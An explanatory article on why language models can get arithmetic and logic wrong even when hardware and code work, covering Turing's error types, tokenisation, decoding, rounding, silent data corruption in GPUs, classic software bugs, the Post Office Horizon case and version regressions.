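# Can machine learning systems be trusted never to make arithmetic or logic errors?

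## What counts as an arithmetic or logic error, and where one can arise

In machine learning, a training procedure rather than a programmer determines how a computer program behaves. The procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit a large number of examples well. The result is a learned model. A language model is a learned model that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a group of digits. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people now use them for arithmetic and deduction, among other tasks.

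A language model can multiply two numbers incorrectly even when its hardware and code work exactly as intended. Many people mistakenly expect language models to be reliable at arithmetic because they run on computers, which have long been known for getting sums right.

### Arithmetic errors, logic errors and false statements

An arithmetic error is a wrong answer to a calculation whose correct answer follows from the definitions of its operations. For example, 127 times 82 is 10,414 by the definition of multiplication, and this doesn't depend on any measurement.

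A logic error is a conclusion that does not follow from the premises or rules given. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gives an example from GPT-5.2, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2025. The task was to find the fewest colours needed for a network of five points so that no two linked points share a colour. Point 1 was linked to points 2, 4 and 5, and point 2 was also linked to point 3. Two colours are enough, one for points 1 and 3 and another for the rest, but GPT-5.2 answered three. Some errors could be classed as either arithmetic or logic. For example, when asked whether the string 11000 has an even or an odd number of 1s, the same model wrongly answered odd.

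False statements about the world are a different kind of error. If a model writes that the Danube flows through Madrid, someone has to check a map to find the mistake. Finding a logic error only requires checking whether the conclusion follows from the premises. "All rivers in Spain are salty, the Ebro is a river in Spain, so the Ebro is salty" contains no logic error, although the conclusion is false. "Some birds swim, penguins are birds, so penguins swim" does contain one, although the conclusion is true. Definitions and rules fully determine whether a sum or deduction is correct, so a demand for no errors at all at least has a clear meaning. It is much less clear what the same demand would mean for statements about history or medicine.

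### Turing's two kinds of mistake

The belief that machines cannot make mistakes is older than machine learning. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) discussed the inability to make mistakes as one of the disabilities people ascribed to machines. The paper proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One could take the belief to mean that the machine would reveal itself by its accuracy in arithmetic. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would give wrong answers on purpose. He also thought the belief rested on confusing two kinds of mistake, which he called errors of functioning and errors of conclusion.

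Errors of functioning come from a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently than its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore such faults and discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical fictions and by definition incapable of them. Turing granted that, in that sense, machines never make mistakes. Errors of conclusion can arise only once somebody attaches a meaning to the output, for instance by reading it as an equation or an English sentence. A machine makes an error of conclusion when it types something false, and a machine in perfect working order might do this by typing "0 = 1" repeatedly.

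Turing gave the example of a machine that might have some method for drawing conclusions by scientific induction, that is, by generalising from cases. "We must expect such a method to lead occasionally to erroneous results," he wrote. He had earlier given a human example, that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. The answer to a sum follows from definitions, so a program that applies those definitions needs no induction. But a learned model does sums by generalising from examples, so Turing's warning covers its arithmetic too.

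Near the end of the paper, Turing went further and denied that learned processes give complete certainty of result, because if they did, nobody could unlearn them. This reason doesn't fully support his claim, since a process that could change tomorrow can still be right on every input today. It supports only the weaker claim that learning by itself doesn't guarantee correct results, not that a learned process must sometimes err.

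His remark about attaching a meaning to the output also matters in practice, because error rates depend a little on the grader as well as on the model. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study of how language models add, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had to decide which strings of characters would count as the number 1234. Their grading program removes commas and then takes whichever run of digits is closest to the right sum. By this rule "1,234" is correct, and so is "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999", but "1 234", as many Europeans write it, is wrong.

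### Four places where an error can arise

In a present-day system a wrong answer can start in the physical device, the number format, the written program or the learned function.

A worn or badly made chip can return the wrong result for a multiplication, which is a clear example of Turing's error of functioning. Sometimes the computer then crashes or raises an alarm. When it does neither, engineers call this silent data corruption.

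The number format can alter a result even when the chip works exactly as designed. Computers hold fractional numbers in a fixed number of binary digits and round off whatever does not fit. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Just above 256, the numbers BF16 can hold are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first gives 256 + 2 = 258, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

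In practice, this order varies with the type and number of GPUs (the processors that run most language models) and with how many requests they handle at once. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve such configurations, always choosing the highest-scoring token so that sampling added no randomness. For one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accuracy on competition mathematics problems still had a standard deviation of up to 9% in BF16. The variation almost disappeared in FP32, a format with twice as many bits.

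In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du (2026) examined which decoding steps rounding can affect. With the model, prompt and hardware held constant, switching from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format, changed the output text. Whether the chosen token changed at a step depended mainly on the gap between the two highest scores compared with how much the switch shifted those scores relative to each other. Rounding therefore mostly changes the choice when the top two tokens are nearly tied, and a wrong token with a wide lead most likely has another cause.

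A program has a software bug when its instructions depart from the specification, which states the output the program must give for each input. The chip carries out the faulty instructions as written. Turing attributed errors of functioning to mechanical or electrical faults, so by his definitions a wrong answer caused by a bug is an error of conclusion. Ordinary code splits a language model's text, runs its multiplications, picks its tokens and, in a test, marks its answers. Sato warns that marking programs sometimes misread an answer, so a bug in the checker can look like an error by the model.

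The remaining source of error is the learned function. The weights determine an output for every input, and for some inputs that output is false. The error can't be traced to a faulty line of code, because no line deals with the product of 127 and 82. The code is specified only to multiply and add the weights in a certain way, and it may do that perfectly even when the output is false.

### How a language model answers a sum

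When someone sends a model the text "127*82=", a program first splits the text into tokens. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, a token can be as short as a single character or as long as a full word. Different models split text differently. According to Bie and colleagues, GPT-5's program groups digits in threes from the left, and any one or two digits left over become a separate token. So 127 is one token, and the answer, 10414, becomes "104" followed by "14". Each token has an entry number in the model's vocabulary, which need not be related to the quantity the digits represent. The model therefore has to learn any connection between the token "104" and the quantity 104 during training.

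The way a model splits numbers into tokens affects its accuracy even when the splitting has no bug. GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token over. Making each digit its own token is not an obvious fix, because models that do this misaligned the two numbers more often overall.

The program then looks up a list of numbers for each token and sends the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies by weights, adds up the products and applies a few fixed functions. Course material from Stanford calls the looked-up lists "input embeddings" and the layers "transformer blocks", and shows a last layer that produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. This whole sequence is a single pass. GPT-5 splits both "2*2=" and "127*82=" into four tokens, so both get about the same amount of computation before the first token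 of the answer appears, whereas long multiplication on paper takes more steps for longer numbers.

A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j*. The program then picks a token. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest method, greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. The program can also draw a token at random according to the probabilities. In an invented example, if "103" has a score of 12.3, "104" has 12.0 and nothing else comes close, the probabilities are about 57% and 43%. Greedy decoding then always gives "103", while random drawing gives the right token, "104", about 43% of the time.

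The program adds the chosen token to the text and makes another pass to choose the next one, so answers appear from left to right. A person multiplying on paper starts at the right, because carries from there affect the leading digits. A model that writes only the answer has to get the leading digits right first.

Writing out intermediate steps helps with this. If the model first produces 127 × 80 = 10160 and 127 × 2 = 254, later passes take in both results as part of the text. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* explains that the reasoning effort setting controls how many of these intermediate tokens come before the answer, that the default is "none", and that at this setting it helps to ask the model to outline its steps. But the model also chooses the tokens in each step from scores. Sato points out that one wrong multiplication can make the conclusion wrong, and reports that in January 2026 GPT-5.2,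 with written reasoning switched on, still often misjudged whether a short string of parentheses was balanced.

The weights come from training, which Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) summarizes as learning to guess the next word. The procedure compares the model's probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word more probable. Developers usually add later stages, some of which reward right answers to mathematical problems, but nobody writes in the rule for carrying in addition at any stage.

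### A worked case: 127 × 82

The example comes from Sato's search for the smallest problems that a model gets wrong. The prompt was "127*82=", with the instruction to answer with only the integer. With greedy decoding, GPT-5.2 answered 10,314.

To multiply 127 by 82 on paper, one adds 127 × 80, which is 10,160, and 127 × 2, which is 254. In the tens column, 6 and 5 make 11, so one writes 1 and carries 1. In the hundreds column, 1, 2 and the carried 1 make 4, and the total is 10,414. Without the carry, the total is 10,314, which is GPT-5.2's answer. This match does not prove that the model added partial products and lost a carry. If GPT-5.2 splits numbers into tokens as GPT-5 does, the only wrong token is "103", which should have been "104", and the next token, "14", is correct. The model very probably wrote no working before its answer, given the instruction and the default setting. OpenAI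 also accepts the temperature setting, the usual way to request greedy decoding, only when reasoning effort is "none".

A chip fault is an unlikely cause, because Sato published the commands for readers to run themselves, and a stray fault would not recur at the same sum on machine after machine. The number format is harder to rule out from outside, since rounding could have decided between "103" and "104" if their scores were almost equal. But the weights would still have failed to give the right token a clearly higher score.

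A model can give a wrong answer without any of these faults. A clerk who had all the weights on paper and did every multiplication and addition by hand, without rounding or mistakes, would also arrive at "103" if the weights gave it the higher score. The program was supposed to output the highest-scoring token, and it did. In Turing's terms, this is an error of conclusion without an error of functioning. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a smaller model whose weights Alibaba has published, answered 2 when Sato asked for 1 × 1.

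GPT-5.2 is no longer new, and OpenAI's current developer guide covers the GPT-6.2 family. A later model may well get this multiplication right, but people have given four different answers to whether any model can be relied on to get every multiplication right. Some expect whatever runs on computers to calculate well because computers have done so for so long. Others hold that training must aim for correct answers on every valid input instead of a low average error. A more practical proposal is to run a model many times, or use several models, and take a vote, on the theory that the mistakes will cancel out. And many engineers would have the model pass the problem to ordinary programs, which would do the calculating and checking.

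## The view that machines do not make mistakes, and the hardware record behind it

People who expect a language model to calculate correctly because it runs on a computer have good evidence that computers are reliable. A modern GPU carries out hundreds of trillions of multiplications and additions a second, and most GPUs do this for years without anyone finding a wrong result. This reliability comes from the way circuits represent numbers, codes that repair stored data, and mathematical proofs about the arithmetic circuits.

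### How computers keep errors out

Inside a chip, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Suppose a circuit runs on 1 volt, and interference from neighbouring wires lowers a 1 to 0.85 volts. The next component treats anything well above half a volt as a 1 and puts out a signal close to 1 volt, which removes the disturbance. In an analogue machine, where the voltage itself represents the number, the missing 0.15 volts would carry over into every later result. A digital machine can therefore run trillions of steps without small disturbances adding up. Only a disturbance big enough to turn a 1 into a 0, or the reverse, causes an error.

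Memory chips can correct a flipped bit (a bit is one binary digit). In 1950 Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a code that finds and corrects a single such error. To store the number 11, which is 1011 in binary, the code puts the four digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and adds check bits in positions 1, 2 and 4.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
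| Purpose | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After position 6 flips | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Check bit 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. Check bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. After the bit in position 6 flips, check 1 still passes, but checks 2 and 4 fail because their positions contain an odd number of 1s. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit, 2 + 4 = 6, and the memory flips it back. This works for any single flip because each position belongs to a different combination of checks.

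This version fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, so the memory flips position 5 too, leaving three bits wrong. Server memory therefore usually has one more check bit, which makes the total number of 1s even. After two flips, that total is still even but other checks fail, so the memory can report an error instead of making a bad repair.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that such codes are ineffective against three or more bit flips and can't detect errors that occur during a computation. If an arithmetic unit adds 5 and 6 and gets 10, the memory will store 10 with valid check bits.

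Arithmetic units need a different safeguard, and testing alone can't provide it. Two 64-bit inputs can form about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, which would take about 10²² years to test at a billion pairs a second. In formal verification, engineers write the specification and the circuit design in a logical language, and a program checks a proof that the design meets the specification for every input. For the designs it covers, this is the closest thing anyone has to a guarantee of correct arithmetic.

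### The Pentium division flaw

Chip makers invested heavily in formal verification after Intel sold a processor that sometimes divided incorrectly. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, traced errors in his work on prime numbers to Intel's Pentium chip. The best-known example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727. The correct answer begins 1.33382, but the Pentium gave 1.33374. Multiplying the Pentium's answer by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 less than 4,195,835.

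The Pentium used a version of long division. At each step, it looked up the next digit of the answer in a table, based on the leading bits of the remainder and the divisor. Five entries that should have contained 2 contained 0. A division went wrong only if it used one of these entries, which Intel estimated would happen about once in nine billion random divisions. Because the mistake was in the design, every affected chip gave the same wrong answer to the same division, and no error-correcting code could have detected it.

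Intel offered replacements and set aside $475 million to cover the cost. Over the following years, Intel and AMD proved parts of their arithmetic designs correct. In 2009, Intel engineers reported using formal verification as the main way to validate the part of the Core i7 processor that executes instructions. But a proof about a design applies to a physical chip only if the factory builds the chip as designed and the chip stays that way.

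### Passing faults and defective chips

A particle from space can flip a bit in a healthy chip. The chip then works normally, so repeating the calculation gives the right result. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes, which is 2¹², the number a single flipped bit would add. Investigators found no software bug, so a cosmic ray became the usual explanation, although nobody could prove it. Altenbernd and colleagues describe silent errors from radiation as comparatively rare on the ground but expect them to matter more if companies put data centres in space.

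Manufacturing defects and wear are a bigger problem, since a damaged chip can go on producing wrong results for months. Google engineers call a processor core with this problem "mercurial". In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) report a few such cores per several thousand machines. According to the paper's abstract, these cores had passed their manufacturing tests, and a small change in a program could greatly change how reliably it ran.

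Facebook's engineers had found the same thing. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports hundreds of faulty processors in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of servers, with errors that engineers could reproduce. One core calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156, though it calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. A program that used the result to determine a file's size therefore treated the file as empty.

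In 2025 Meta put silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. Meta attributes the higher figure to denser circuits in the accelerators that run AI models. Neither figure includes a time period or a number of calculations, so they show how common faulty devices are, not how often a calculation goes wrong.

The problem also occurs outside AI hardware. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, traced a series of decryption failures to one instruction on one rented cloud machine. The instruction, which multiplies without carrying, sometimes returned a wrong answer. Rubrik noticed because a data check in its encryption method failed; most arithmetic has no such check.

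### What faulty chips do to the training of language models

Training a large model can use thousands of GPUs for months, so even rare defects turn up. At each step the GPUs calculate a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the change to each weight. They then combine their gradients, which lets one GPU's error spread to the whole model. Engineers track progress with the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text.

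Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with the instructions in a fixed order, so any difference between their results came from the fault. In one experiment, the researchers overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy machine's after every block of computation, to stop errors from building up. Three of the fifteen faulty machines made no errors in this experiment, and the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one type of block.

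The effect on a single training step was small. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size. When the researchers let errors accumulate, the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's, but the loss stayed nearly identical, so someone watching only the loss would have had no reason to suspect the hardware.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B further on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's model, and their answers differed from its answers no more than if the training examples had come in a different order. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a set called CosmosQA, and the resulting model scored zero, against about 91% for the healthy machine's model. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With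 Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, links the amount of damage to how stable the training already is.

These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty machine. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs, using evidence from production clusters at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, where a few bad GPUs work among thousands of good ones. In one incident, a GPU calculated remainders incorrectly while processing token numbers. A remainder after division by the vocabulary size must be smaller than the vocabulary, but the faulty result referred to an entry that didn't exist, and the program crashed. The error message pointed to correct code, so engineers would look for a software bug.

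Other faults were harder to diagnose. ByteDance ran one training job ten times from the same saved state. The loss jumped in runs 1 and 2, was normal in runs 3 and 4, and jumped again in several later runs at different steps. When the team replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others only once in a hundred million replays. Temperature readings, clock speeds and error-correction counts looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective ones.

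Testing chips before use would not solve this, because many of the faults developed later. Only a quarter of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, and 40% appeared about a year after they entered service. ByteDance addresses this by giving two groups of machines identical work and comparing the results bit by bit. It has dealt with 40 incidents this way.

A second ByteDance team tried to catch errors during training. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three caused a visible failure. The team reran a faulty matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on one of the GPUs. The correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, but the GPU sometimes returned nearly zero, sometimes a large number with the wrong sign, and sometimes infinity.

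The two teams disagree about whether error-correcting codes rule out memory errors. Zheng and colleagues exclude memory as a source of their incidents because these codes protect it. But Lei and colleagues found a stored number in which one bit had flipped without triggering the code, even though such codes are designed to correct single flips. They suspect that the protection itself had failed. This one case shows that memory errors can occur despite the code, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

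Real faults occur unpredictably, so they are a poor way to compare different parts of a model. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits while training small models. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others, even though these errors barely changed the loss at first. Errors elsewhere in the forward calculation often caused larger jumps in the loss, but the model mostly recovered as training continued.

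Xia and colleagues then tested a set of protections on two models with about a billion parameters or fewer. These included calculating the queries and keys twice and repeating a training step when the results differed. With 100,000 corrupted values per injection, unprotected training broke down completely, while protected training ended close to the fault-free result. Protection added 1.65% to one model's running time and 6.76% to the other's. The injected errors were far more frequent than real ones, and each disappeared after one calculation. The test therefore did not cover permanent defects, which could make a chip repeat the same mistake in both calculations and pass the check.

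A hardware error during training can thus affect a model's output even when the model later runs on working chips. If the error changes the weights and engineers don't notice, those chips will carry out every operation correctly on the wrong weights.

### Rounding follows the rules

A chip can give a surprising result without being faulty. Most processors follow IEEE 754, a standard for arithmetic with fractional numbers. It requires the chip to round the exact result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to a number the format can hold, normally the nearest one. If two are equally near, the chip must choose the one whose last binary digit is 0.

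The common 64-bit format can't hold 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, because their binary expansions never end. The stored versions of 0.1 and 0.2 are slightly too large and the stored 0.3 is slightly too small. As in BF16, the order of additions then matters:

- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001. The sum of the stored 0.1 and 0.2 falls exactly halfway between two available numbers, and the rule for ties selects the upper one, which prints as 0.30000000000000004. Adding 0.3 produces another tie, and the result again goes up.
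- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The errors in the stored 0.2 and 0.3 cancel, so their sum is exactly 0.5, and adding 0.1 then gives the available number closest to 0.6.

A chip that returned 0.6 in the first case would violate the standard. Both answers are correct results of the operations the programmer requested, and the programmer is responsible for choosing a format and an order that suit the purpose. Whole numbers that fit the format don't have this problem, so rounding would not explain why a calculator program got 127 × 82 wrong.

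The order in which a language model adds numbers can depend on how many requests the server is handling, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured how much the order of additions affects a model's answers. It sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used programs that kept the order of additions fixed regardless of how many requests the server was handling at once, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the server ran more slowly.

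Fixing the order can add much less time in training. Zheng and colleagues report that it changed the time per step by less than 0.01%. They depend on it to find faulty GPUs, since a difference between two runs is evidence of a fault only if healthy machines always produce the same result. But getting the same answer on every run doesn't make it correct. The varying answers about Feynman's birthplace were both true, because Queens is in New York City, while a model that gives 10,314 for 127 × 82 on a perfectly repeatable server will give that answer every time, although the correct product is 10,414.

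### How often the hardware fails

Lei and colleagues reported 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, a rough rate of one silent fault per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Other companies have reported similar rates. Google estimated that silent faults disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two. Meta counted six in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, although it counted only faults that interrupted the job.

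If a GPU does a hundred trillion operations a second, a cautious assumption for current hardware, ByteDance's figure amounts to one incident per 7 × 10²³ operations. An incident can involve many wrong operations, and the monitoring checked only some of the calculations, so the true error rate is higher. Just 13 GPUs accounted for all 18 incidents, so a typical GPU is more reliable than the average suggests, and a defective one is much less reliable.

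So people who trust computers to do arithmetic are almost right about the hardware. Chips do fail, but so rarely that a faulty one is seldom the best explanation for a wrong sum. They reliably carry out the operations a program specifies, but in a language model those operations are calculations with the model's weights, not the sum the user asked for.

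## How software bugs differ from the errors of a learned model

A programmer who finds a bug in ordinary software, including one that produces wrong arithmetic, can usually identify the faulty instruction and replace it. Nobody can do that when a language model gets 127 × 82 wrong, though people often call such an error a bug and expect the developer to fix it in the next version.

### A bug that survived a proof

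Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part of the list that could contain it. The program keeps two positions, low and high, and checks the entry halfway between them. If that entry is too small, the search continues in the upper half; if it is too large, in the lower half. The specification is short. The program must return the position of the value or report that the list doesn't contain it.

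In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that the version he wrote for Java's standard library did not always do this. The faulty line calculated the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. Java's ordinary whole numbers have 32 bits and go no higher than 2,147,483,647. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, the true sum is 3,500,000,000, which doesn't fit. The computer keeps only the last 32 bits, which here means subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296, and gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648. No list has an entry at a negative position, so the program stops with an error.

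The chip worked correctly, because Java's rules require this result. The bug could appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, and it was in the library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The same bug was in *Programming Pearls*, a well-known 1986 book by Jon Bentley, who had proved his program correct and then tested it. His proof relied on the claim that this line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down. That is true in mathematics, where whole numbers have no upper limit, but false for 32-bit numbers whose sum is too large. Every step of the proof could therefore be valid without the proof applying to a real computer. *A survey of binary search* mentions numerous discussions of whether the algorithm or the integer type is to blame for the bug.

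One repair is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2. With the same numbers, the difference is 500,000,000, half of it is 250,000,000, and the midpoint is 1,750,000,000, so no intermediate result is too large. Bloch also suggested a repair for C, but he had to correct it in 2008 because it still added the two positions as signed numbers, and the C standard doesn't define what happens when such a sum overflows. He concluded that programmers need both proofs and tests, and that even together these rarely give certainty, since testing every possible input is seldom feasible.

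### Proof and testing in compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions for the chip, so a bug in the compiler can make correct code give wrong results. Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They translated each random program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. The rules of C allowed only one output for each program, so any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong, and the team used a majority vote to judge which one was probably wrong. The vote worked well because they never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

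The team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler it tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a comparison, so 1 came out greater than 255. It may have treated 255 as −1, since the two have the same eight bits in different number formats.

CompCert is a compiler with a machine-checked proof that the translated program does what the original code specifies. Csmith found wrong results in CompCert too. In one case, the original code tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a value that could only be 0 or 1, and the translated program evaluated this as false. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that first reads the code, and the proof did not cover that part. In two other cases, the proof relied on an incomplete description of the PowerPC chip. One instruction holds a 16-bit number, which can't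 be lower than −32,768. The description left out this limit, and CompCert produced the instruction with −44,432. The next program in the chain rejected the number, so the bug didn't lead to a wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the middle part of CompCert, the part that rewrites programs to make them faster, although they found bugs in that part of every other compiler they tested. After about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could not find any wrong-code errors. Csmith did not generate fractional numbers, text strings or recursion, so its tests gave no evidence about those. This is still an impressive result for proof. The bugs that Csmith did find in CompCert were in unproved code and in assumptions about the machine. Bentley's proof also failed because of an assumption about the machine.

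### What misplaced trust cost in court

In Britain, trust in accounting software led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of people. The Post Office kept its branches' accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, though in many cases no money was missing. At a branch in Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, the screen did not clear after a transfer of £8,000. Each further press of the Enter key recorded the transfer again, which produced a false shortfall of £24,000. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had repeatedly caused such shortfalls. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*, the government introduced legislation in 2024 to overturn around 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence. The Post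 Office is still contesting appeals over older software, including Capture.

English law made it hard for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the presumption questionable from the start because the Law Commission's conclusions were incorrect. Bugs are not always obvious: Bloch's overflow stayed hidden for nine years, and the compiler bugs silently produced wrong code. Sub-postmasters also had little chance of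 finding evidence of a fault, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records.

The presumption would suit language models even less, because a court could correctly find that the computer was working properly when GPT-5.2 gave the wrong answer, 10,314, for 127 × 82.

Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, accepted that Horizon had shown the presumption to be flawed, but raised the concern that changing it could slow down cases. In February 2026 several members of the House of Lords tried to add a test for computer evidence to a bill on victims and courts. *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), a briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, explains that the amendment would have set requirements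 for admitting such evidence. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), one supporter complained that the ministry was taking too long to act on the views it had collected.

On 10 March Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the sub-postmasters, told the Lords about a meeting with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament, he had the impression that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and not through legislation. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the ministry's request for views as closed, without an outcome, and the government that made it had left office. Courts in England and Wales therefore still appear to apply the same presumption in late 2026.

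### When a software bug looks like a model's own error

In August 2025, Claude users began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the software that runs the model. One bug sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the start and 16% in the worst hour. Another sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't fit, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English answer.

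The third bug could easily have produced a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. A compiler bug sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, which could exclude the most probable token. Suppose a model was asked for 127 × 82, and its weights gave "104" the highest score and "103" the second highest. If the bug excluded "104", the software would pick "103", and the user would probably read 10,314 instead of 10,414, with no sign that the weights had favored the right token.

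The complaints alone did not reveal the cause. Each bug had different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, which together looked like random deterioration. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. But several pieces of evidence pointed to the software:

- The second and third bugs did not affect the Claude models that customers used through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A fault in the weights would have appeared there too.
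- Engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the third bug without the rest of the system. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor.
- Anthropic could undo the changes to its software one at a time while leaving the models alone.

Anthropic couldn't reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution.

An earlier workaround had hidden the third bug, which was in the compiler. Anthropic added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025 engineers traced that problem to calculations that used 16 bits in one place and 32 in another. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug.

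This case shows why randomness is a poor way to tell software bugs from learned errors, even though people often describe software as deterministic and models as random. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on which operations ran before or after the faulty one and even on whether debugging tools were on. A learned error can recur every time, like GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 with greedy decoding. Most of the randomness in a model's answers comes from a few lines of ordinary code that draw the next token by chance. Asking the same question again therefore can't show whether a wrong answer comes from a bug or from the weights. A better test is to run the same weights on different software and see whether the error remains.

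### Whether a repair breaks something else

To correct a learned error, a developer usually trains the model further or trains a new one. Either way the weights change, and many of the same weights contribute to every answer. Training that makes "104" more probable after "127*82=" can therefore change the answers to other arithmetic problems.

When an update turns a right answer into a wrong one, researchers call the change a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measured these flips in image classifiers, and *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them common in language processing even after the slightest changes to training. Adding training examples, an obvious way to repair a weakness, has the same side effect. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), models trained on more data were more accurate overall but failed on some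 questions that the old model had answered correctly.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips in real releases of small language models. They used greedy decoding, so chance in picking tokens could not cause the changes. Two of their tests were mathematical: GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a harder set drawn from competitions. Accuracy rose in every case, but so did the number of newly wrong answers:

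| Update | GSM8K: gain in accuracy (percentage points) | GSM8K: right answers that became wrong | MATH: gain in accuracy (percentage points) | MATH: right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) | 7.5 | 180 of 3,437 (5.2%) |
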